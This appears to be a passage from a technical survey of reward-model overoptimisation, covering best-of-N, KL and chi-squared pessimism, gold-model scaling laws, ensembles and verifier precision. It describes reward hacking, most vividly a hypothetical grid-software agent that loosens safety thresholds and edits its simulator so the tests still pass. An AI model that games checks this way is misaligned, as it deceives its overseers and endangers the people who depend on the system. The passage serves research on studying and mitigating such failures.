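With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than picking an answer at random. With the two largest, it did about as well as pessimism or slightly better. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a very high value. Accuracy with the weakest model rose before it fell as N increased, so a developer who stopped at a smaller N would have avoided much of the loss.

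Huang and colleagues suspect that the methods perform so similarly because answers are scored only as right or wrong. In that case, the ideal generator raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and best-of-N's guarantee then nearly matches the lower bound. They expect a larger gap between the methods under finer-grained scoring, such as grading the proof as well as the answer, but leave that experiment to future work.

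Sriraman and Block define the goal as a high win rate, the probability that an output beats a random output from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about such pairs. They argue that this fits practice better, since developers train and evaluate reward models on comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error, even though best-of-N still makes the same choices. They also doubt that a numerical true reward exists when the only evidence for it is people's choices between pairs.

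Under these definitions, best-of-N loses at most about N times the pairwise error, plus the part of the good generator's probability that lies above roughly N times the reference model's. The lower bound for any method has the same form, so a tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But the first term grows with N, and too many draws still lead to overoptimisation. The proposed remedy is to draw N texts, keep the top 1/M of them by score and return one of those at random. N can then grow freely while M limits how hard the system optimises. When the goal is a high win rate, the chi-squared method can provably be worse than this one by an arbitrarily large factor.

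The opening example is small enough to compare all of these methods when someone who knows the truth picks the best setting for each.

| Method | Best setting | Acceptable outputs at that setting (%) | Where it falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 1.44 | 56 | as β approaches 0 |
| Best-of-N | N = 3 | 67 | as N grows |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.7 | 71 | at β = 0.1 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | top 60 per cent | 83 | at the top 10 per cent |

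At β = 0.7, the chi-squared penalty gives exactly the robust policy from the previous section. The order of the methods is specific to this example, but every one of them fails completely if pushed far enough. Pessimism and the top-1/M rule make it safe to draw more samples, but a bad choice of β or M is still unsafe, and a user who can't observe the true reward has no direct way to choose them well.

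Maximising average reward and maximising win rate are different goals when some texts are worth far more than others. Suppose one generator's outputs always beat 99 per cent of the reference model's, and another's always beat 99.9 per cent. Their win rates are 0.99 and 0.999. If the second generator's texts are worth ten times as much, its average reward is ten times higher, but its win rate is barely higher. The constructions that make best-of-N suboptimal for average reward use rare, high-value texts like these. Sriraman and Block point out that such texts have little effect on a win rate, which is why their result differs.

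The win rate is just as insensitive to disasters. A system that summarises medical notes could beat the reference model 99 times out of 100 and state a fatal dose once, and its win rate would still be about 0.99. A win rate measured with a pool of human judges also amounts to a Borda count, so it ignores how strongly people feel, as in the Pell Grant example. The win rate seems the better goal for choosing between drafts of a poem. But the average reward is closer to what the user wants when one bad output can outweigh many good ones, even though nobody can measure it precisely.

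When rewards are yes-or-no, maximising the win rate also maximises the probability of an acceptable output, and vice versa. If the reference model's output is acceptable with probability p₀ and the new system's with probability p, and ties count as half a win, the win rate is ½ + ½(p − p₀), which rises with p.

Two of Sriraman and Block's assumptions call for some caution. Their lower bound requires that no single text has positive probability under the reference model, which is false of any language model, though nearly true for long texts. And when outputs are compared with another system's instead of the reference model's, the error term grows by a factor equal to the largest ratio between the two systems' probabilities. Evaluations often compare a small model with a much stronger one, in which case this factor could be very large.

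### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

In all of these results, the worst outcome is a bad text. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when optimising a proxy would be far worse than doing nothing. Their agent chooses a policy, which the environment turns into an outcome. They call the objective consequentialist because the reward depends only on that outcome. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how the environment works and maximises the proxy exactly.

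They compare the result with two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a network with random parameters, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of competently maximising an arbitrary reward function. They expect this value to be much lower, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world for a purpose unrelated to anyone's wishes. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the two baselines.

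Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep the result above the threshold. With V for the threshold and u for the average value of maximising an arbitrary reward plus half its standard deviation, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) · [V · log₂(V/u) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − u))].

The bracket is a KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. It matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must in effect contain a contingency plan with about 1/p good outcomes instead of just one.

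The theorem requires the values of different outcomes to be independent, so that learning the value of one reveals nothing about the others. It also requires the true reward to be independent of which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues relax the first condition by grouping outcomes into clusters, with equal values within a cluster and independent values across clusters. They argue that the number of bits could still be prohibitive.

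Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. An agent acting at random could not do this, because none of its code changes would be accepted. The designer could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

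They also prove that limiting an agent's capability can make a crude proxy useful. Their limited agent maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for moving away from the harmless starting policies. Suppose some of those policies would turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit and aKL penalty that together make the agent do better than doing nothing. They call this Goldilocks' law. The theorem proves only that such a proxy exists, so it doesn't cover every proxy a designer might write. The opening example behaves the same way, with a gain for any β above 0.72 and a loss below it.

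Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces, but the theorem is much weaker than that implies for a system that only writes text. If the outcome is the text itself, a capable generator can produce any text, so p is 1. With a threshold of 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bound is then 4 bits. The bound is higher if prompts count as part of the environment, because the designer must prepare for prompts that have not arrived yet. But even a million equally likely and unrelated kinds of prompt would require only four million bits, or half a megabyte. A modest set of human comparisons takes up more space, although many of its bits would be redundant.

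It is also doubtful that one baseline is much worse than the other for text, since a network with random parameters writes gibberish and a capable generator that maximised a random score would write some other useless text. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead measure damage against the value if nobody deploys the agent. They count a result as catastrophic according to how much of the benefit of past human activity the agent undoes. By this measure, a robot that knocks over a vase and a generator that writes a misleading summary both do harm without causing a catastrophe.

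The conditions are a much better fit for an agent that runs commands and changes systems over months. Here an outcome is a long history of events, any particular history is very hard to bring about, and p may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem's bound depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. With a billion outcomes in the plan and the same values of V and u as before, the bound is about half a gigabyte, which a developer could supply. The bound would reach terabytes per outcome only if acceptable histories were extraordinarily rare, even after grouping similar ones together, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

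Exact maximisation and a fixed proxy are also idealisations. Developers stop training early, penalise departures from the reference model and revise a reward when they notice a system exploiting it. Marklund and colleagues recommend continuing to learn what people want after deployment, and acknowledge that a trained model with frozen parameters is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave open whether such a model still behaves as though it were.

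## Simulations: a large model as the stand-in for the true reward

The proofs show that optimising an imperfect score can lower the true reward, but the point at which this happens depends on the errors of the particular reward model. Finding that point requires measuring the true reward at many stages of optimisation, and each measurement would require many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues later used the same method in their tests of reward-model accuracy.

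### The gold-reward design

The gold reward model's scores count as the true reward. The researchers use this model to label pairs of outputs, then train smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They optimise a language model against one proxy without using the gold scores, and record how the proxy and gold scores change.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with six billion parameters, trained on human comparisons in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth of them for testing. The output with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human raters. The researchers then optimised a language model, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, usually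 with no KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores so that the language model's average before optimisation was 0 and one unit was a standard deviation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48), while best-of-1,000 returned a sentence about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Results for single prompts are erratic, and the regular curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

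### The KL cost of best-of-N

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against the KL divergence from the optimised model to the reference model. For best-of-N they took this divergence from a standard formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-N, which is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

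| N | KL | √KL | Average score of the best draw | Highest possible average at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 3.25 | 3.44 |

The last two columns assume normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. Under that assumption, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2 · KL), and best-of-N comes within 10% of that limit. Its KL divergence grows much more slowly than the number of samples, so going from 64 samples to 1,024 adds less than 3 to the divergence.

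Many papers treat the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved it is an upper bound. The derivation of the equality assumes that no two draws tie, but ties are common when the model has few possible outputs or the score is yes or no. In the running example, where a perfect score accepts b and c, the true divergence is 0.46 at N = 4 and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 3.17 at N = 64, although by then almost every extra draw is wasted.

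Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. At N = 1,024, this means every output's probability must be far below one in a million. Long free-form answers probably meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound, along with bounds for other divergences. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the bound is N − 1 − log N, or about 59 at N = 64. It is this large because best-of-N makes the reference model's worst outputs extremely rare.

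### How the gold score rises and falls

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold scores:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − γ log d)

The constants α and γ depend on the proxy and the method. (Gao and colleagues write γ as β, which here is not the regularisation strength.) The α term describes the gain from optimisation and the γ term the damage from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the damage to extremal failures, in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

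The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2γ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If a proxy's curve peaks at N = 64, best-of-N would need nearly 900,000 samples to lose the whole gain. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Few developers will draw 900,000 samples per prompt, but a long training run can keep moving away from the reference model without adding any computation when the system is used.

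These formulas describe curves, and nobody derived them from an account of how reward models fail. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, but it also predicted the scores up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimisation.

Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy and only γ fell as the proxy grew. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than the other method to reach the same gold score, so a KL budget that suits one method is little guide to what suits the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores rather than KL.

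The size of the optimised model mattered less than the researchers expected. A six-billion-parameter model started with better outputs than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a later simulation suggests that problems can appear sooner in larger models.

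*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applies the design to creative writing. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories, where the preferred story was the one with more votes. The proxies, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of producing a number. Some reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 130 of training, while that of a 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 320. Raychev and colleagues counted steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL, so the results may be compatible if larger models move further in KL with each step.

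Larger judges kept helping even when they were bigger than the writer. But the reasoning judges, which agreed with the gold labels more often at every size, usually produced worse writers. Writers trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, and the difference exceeded sampling noise in five. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

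Gao and colleagues found that more training comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but here α and γ did not follow a simple trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not.

### A law for the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing relation. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, they argue that the achievable gain in true reward grows as

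√(min{log M, K}).

The model assumes a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The data consist of M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards or the prompt, and a label for the better response in each pair. The reference policy chooses admissible responses without using the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy has access to the comparisons, and its average KL divergence from the reference policy can be at most K.

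The upper limit on its gain Δ follows from two separate arguments, one about the budget and one about the data. For the budget, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one, plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen reward exceeds μ, for some positive t. Under the reference policy that reward is a normal draw, and the average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). So

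tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The data limit rests on counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data reveal nothing about any other response, whose expected reward is still μ. At best, then, the policy finds the highest reward among the admissible responses that appear in the data, of which there are about 2pM at most. The maximum of that many normal draws exceeds μ by no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average. Both limits hold at once:

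Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The other half of the proof shows that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes no more than M comparisons and ranks them completely, so 100,000 comparisons are enough to rank 447 responses. For each prompt, the policy draws about eᴷ of the admissible ranked responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-N with N = eᴷ, and its KL divergence is at most K. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels make the ranking slightly less accurate, but the loss vanishes as M grows.

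The construction ranks only √(2M) responses, so its result has √M inside the logarithm where the upper limit has M. Since log √M is half of log M, the upper limit is larger by a factor of about √2 when both the data and the budget are large. For 100,000 comparisons, an unlimited budget and p = 1, the upper limit is 4.9 standard deviations and the construction achieves about 3.0.

The model accounts for the early square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed, but not for the later fall. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so the average proxy score of any policy that uses only the data and the prompt equals its average true reward. More optimisation can therefore increase the KL divergence without raising the average true reward, but it cannot lower that average. So the law concerns the height of the peak, and a real reward model's errors determine what happens beyond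 it.

### The experiment, and what ten times more data buys

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and came from the Qwen3 family, as did the language model that generated the responses. The training data had 1,000 prompts with 300 separate pairs of responses each, or 300,000 comparisons in all. For evaluation, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They trained proxies on ten amounts of data between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold gain each proxy reached at any N.

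They then fitted the gains with a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), and repeated the fit with three other functions of M in place of √(log M). The table gives R², the share of the variation in the gains that each fit explains. Exponential tilting, the alternative to best-of-N, reweights the sampled responses to approximate the KL-penalised optimum.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
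|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | exponential tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they give much weaker grounds for preferring √(log M) to log M. Over this range the two functions are almost linearly related, with an R² of about 0.998. For the smallest proxy, the paper's significance test could not distinguish them, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The test did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

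If the gain is simply proportional to √(log M), ten times more data has the following effect.

| Comparisons | √(log M) | Increase in gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 30,000 | 2.83 to 3.21 | 13 per cent |
| 30,000 to 300,000 | 3.21 to 3.55 | 11 per cent |
| 300,000 to 3 million | 3.55 to 3.86 | 9 per cent |

To double the gain, a developer would have to raise M to the fourth power, which means going from 3,000 comparisons to about 80 trillion. A large fitted constant would change the percentages, but returns would still diminish. Whatever the two fitted numbers are, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million adds about nine-tenths as much as going from 30,000 to 300,000.

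More data also justifies harder optimisation. The upper limit suggests raising K by log 10 (about 2.3) for every tenfold increase in M, which in best-of-N means drawing ten times as many samples. The more cautious calculation from the construction suggests drawing about three times as many.

The close fit does not confirm the mechanism in the proof. In the proof's model, comparisons give no information about responses they leave out. Every response in the evaluation was new, so the model, taken literally, predicts no gain. The proxies improved because they had learned features that old and new texts share, which the probability p represents only loosely. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed. On the four prompts the researchers examined, very low scores were more common than equally extreme high ones.

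The law also describes data added in one particular way: M grew only through new prompts, each with 300 comparisons, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. A developer could see smaller returns from collecting more comparisons on the same prompts, or larger returns from spreading them over more prompts. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train a language model against the proxies.

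### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

In 2023, Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. replaced the single proxy with an ensemble. This reduced overoptimisation, but the optimised models could still exploit errors that all the ensemble's members shared.

There are three common ways to combine the members' scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect them in one formula for a pessimistic score:

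−β · log(average of exp(−r/β) over the members).

The exact formula gives the ordinary average of the scores when β is very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals their average minus a variance penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score a response 2 and the other two score it 0, so the average is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.18 and the penalized average is 1.28. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the penalized average is −1.6, which is far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because these have too few members to estimate anything finer. Their argument is purely theoretical.

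Disagreement among the members is useful only if it shows where they are wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging removes. If J members have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

With five ensemble members and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the variance falls to 0.6σ². If the errors are normally distributed, the upper bound on how much best-of-N can overstate quality is proportional to the square root of this variance, so using five members instead of one lowers the bound by 23 per cent. At this correlation, adding more members can't bring the total reduction above 29 per cent.

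Afrin and Shihab also prove that detecting an error shared by every member of an ensemble requires information beyond the members' scores. If every member gives long summaries the same undeserved bonus, the scores are exactly what they would be if long summaries really were that much better. This is a problem for pessimism about disagreement, because the members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same language model, so they may share errors.

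A newer method works with a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of GRPO, which compares each output's reward with its group's average, so an error does most harm when it puts an output on the wrong side of that average. The method calculates how small a change to the reward model's final layer would move each output across the average, and gives less weight to outputs that a small change would move.

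The method was tested on summarisation and instruction following, with a gold model as the judge. It had the highest gold win rate in most settings, ahead of an ensemble with a variance penalty and several other remedies. It is also simpler to run than an ensemble, since it needs no additional reward models. But it measures how fragile a score is, so it can miss errors that are stable. For example, if a reward model wrongly gives a large bonus for length, the bonus would probably remain after any small change to the final layer.

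Pessimism can also penalize unfamiliar outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score before choosing the best of N. The true reward in their experiments was whether the final answer was correct, so they didn't need a gold model. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems, which supplied the network's training data, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that weren't used to train the network.

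| Selection rule | Mathematics, best N (%) | Mathematics, N = 512 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, best N (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with the penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline in mathematics. On BIG-Bench Hard, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response. Using the reward model evidently made results worse there, and a penalty could only limit the damage. A preference for typical responses would also count against an unusual answer that is right.

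### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing when the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. With the penalty, training settled closer to the reference model, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher than without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

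Stopping at the peak matters most when the decline after it is steep. Raychev and colleagues rated writers using Elo, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. Between their peak and the end of training, writers lost an average of 60 points with judges that answered at once and 130 with judges that reasoned first. In one run, a writer trained against a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501. By that step, a writer trained against the same judge without the special training had reached 542. A developer would have concluded that training the judge was well worth it if they had stopped at the peak, but the opposite if they had run to the end.

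Stronger regularisation isn't a safe way to make up for poor timing. When Raychev and colleagues varied β with a judge that answered immediately, scores peaked at 1,122 points with the weakest setting, 0.002, and at fewer than 400 with 0.1. The runs were fairly short, and the strongly regularised models had barely changed by the end.

Outside a simulation, a developer has only the proxy score, which usually keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. Collecting new human comparisons at intervals during training would reveal the decline, though noisily, and the developer could also use them to retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that such retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains, but they derived this from their formula and did not test it. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal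 stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula adds γ · d · log k to the final gold score, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up.

### A gold model is not a user

In these simulations, the gold model is correct by definition, so the proxy is wrong whenever the two disagree. This can give strange results, as it did for the riddle. At N = 30,000, the proxy selected an answer that described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability". That answer's gold score was 0.55, higher than the score for "A sponge".

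Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. It also leaves out most of what makes human labels difficult, such as hidden context and minorities of raters who want something else, because all the labels come from one gold model. Aouad and colleagues add random errors to their labels, but the labels are still all based on a single score.

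Shared biases are harder to assess. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies on the same GPT-3 architecture, and Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 for everything. If a gold model and its proxy both favour long answers, an optimised model that pads its answers will appear to improve, and the simulation will place the peak too late or miss the decline. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold model from a different family, but different families can still share biases. A gold model's scores may also become unreliable on heavily optimised text unlike its training data.

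Raychev and colleagues made a small check of this kind. They asked another judge, with 235 billion parameters, to compare stories by writers from the two kinds of training. According to the gold model, which answers at once, training with judges that also answer at once had produced clearly better writers. The other judge preferred the stories by these writers in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. This judge also came from the Qwen3 family.

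In one of the runs that the gold model rated highly, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold model compares two stories at a time, so it cannot detect this repetition, but a user who asked for several stories would notice it at once.

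## Tests and audits of verifiers on checkable tasks

A gold model's scores are true only by definition, but in mathematics and programming researchers can often check a verifier against independently established answers. They can then count its false positives (wrong outputs it accepts) and false negatives (correct outputs it rejects).

### What verifiers check and what they leave out

| Verifier | What it checks | What it leaves out |
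|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules | whether the formal statement means what the user meant |
| Answer matching | that the final answer equals a stored one | the reasoning, and correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Test suite | a program's behaviour on chosen inputs | its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Learned outcome verifier | how likely a finished output is to be correct, judging from labelled examples | errors that the examples did not cover |
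| Process verifier | whether an unfinished output is sound or promising so far | what the generator will actually write next |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call a proof checker an oracle because any proof it accepts is correct. This guarantee covers only the formal statement, which somebody has to translate from ordinary language. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a translator who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one the user intended. If the translator adds contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof of it.

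Answer matching needs a stored answer, so it works for training and evaluation but can't check the answer to a user's new problem. It may reject 1/2 because the stored answer is 0.5. It also doesn't check the working, so a model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions gets full credit a quarter of the time.

A test suite can miss ordinary mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that passed the original tests of two programming benchmarks but failed a longer set. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

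Learned outcome verifiers don't need a stored answer or a formal language. Like reward models, they can be discriminative (returning a number) or generative. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares the two kinds with equal compute and finds discriminative verifiers more practical at realistic compute budgets.

Process verifiers differ in what they estimate. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, define an ideal verifier as one that accepts a partial text exactly when some continuation would make it acceptable. This condition is weak for ordinary prose, because a proof with a false first line can still be completed if the writer can retract the line. Other process verifiers estimate whether the latest step is correct, or how likely the generator is to reach the right answer from there.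 These two estimates can differ, because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

### The precision of accepted outputs

Let p be the probability that a sampled output is correct, t the verifier's true-positive rate (the share of correct outputs it accepts), and f its false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs it accepts). *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines both rates using the reference model's probabilities, so they depend on the generator as well as the verifier. If the generator starts making subtler mistakes, f can rise even if the verifier is unchanged.

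A single draw is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The precision, which is the probability that an accepted output is correct, is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula. A system that samples until an output passes returns the first one accepted, and earlier rejections don't affect whether that output is correct. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the precision is 0.18/0.26 = 0.69 when p is 0.2, and 0.018/0.116 = 0.16 when p is 0.02.

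More draws raise only the chance that the system returns something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact probability that N draws end in a correct output if the system picks at random among those that pass. It is the precision times 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the chance that one draw passes. The table compares this probability with coverage for the same t and f.

| Draws | Coverage, p = 0.2 (%) | Returns a correct output (%) | Coverage, p = 0.02 (%) | Returns a correct output (%) |
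|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 59 | 48 | 8 | 6 |
| 16 | 97 | 69 | 28 | 13 |
| 64 | 100 | 69 | 73 | 16 |

At p = 0.02 and 64 draws, at least one draw is usually correct, but the system returns a wrong output 84 per cent of the time.

The formula is easier to use with odds. A verifier's accepting an output multiplies the odds that it is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. Reaching a precision of 0.9 at p = 0.02 would require multiplying the odds by 441, so with t at 0.9, f would have to fall to about 0.002. A verifier that seems good on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where people most want to draw many samples. If f is zero, as with a proof checker, the precision is 1 for any positive t, and false negatives only increase the number of draws needed.

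These calculations apply to one problem at a time. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would give 96 per cent coverage. Measured coverage is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Putting averages of p, t and f into the formula can therefore give a badly wrong answer.

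### Wrong programs that pass

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit with two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it also passed a much larger set of tests. The original tests rejected no correct programs, so t was 1 and every verifier error was a false positive.

Weaker models had lower precision. For several of them, even unlimited attempts would leave accuracy below that of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The models are old now, but the same limit would apply to any pair where the stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt exceeds the weaker model's precision.

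Iyengar reports that stronger models' wrong programs pass more often, which seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. Among 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. The results are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues count false positives as a share of accepted programs, while Iyengar counts them as a share of wrong ones. If a weak model with the lower rate is right 10 per cent of the time and a strong model with the higher rate is right 90 per cent of the time, wrong programs make up 12 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs but 3 per cent of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes.

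Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program that passed, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave 0 if none passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they subtracted nothing for extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

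A small positive limit on attempts comes from mixing easy and hard problems, not from the precision formula alone. If all problems were alike, the average gain from an accepted program would be the same at every attempt, so a user should either keep going or never start. Suppose t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 again, the penalty is 1, and half the problems have p = 0.2 while the other half have p = 0.02. The first attempt gains an average of 0.10 on an easy problem and loses 0.08 on a hard one. By the third attempt, most of the remaining problems are hard and the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, so the user should stop after two. For some weaker models, including the Code Llama family, false positives increased only slowly with more attempts, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

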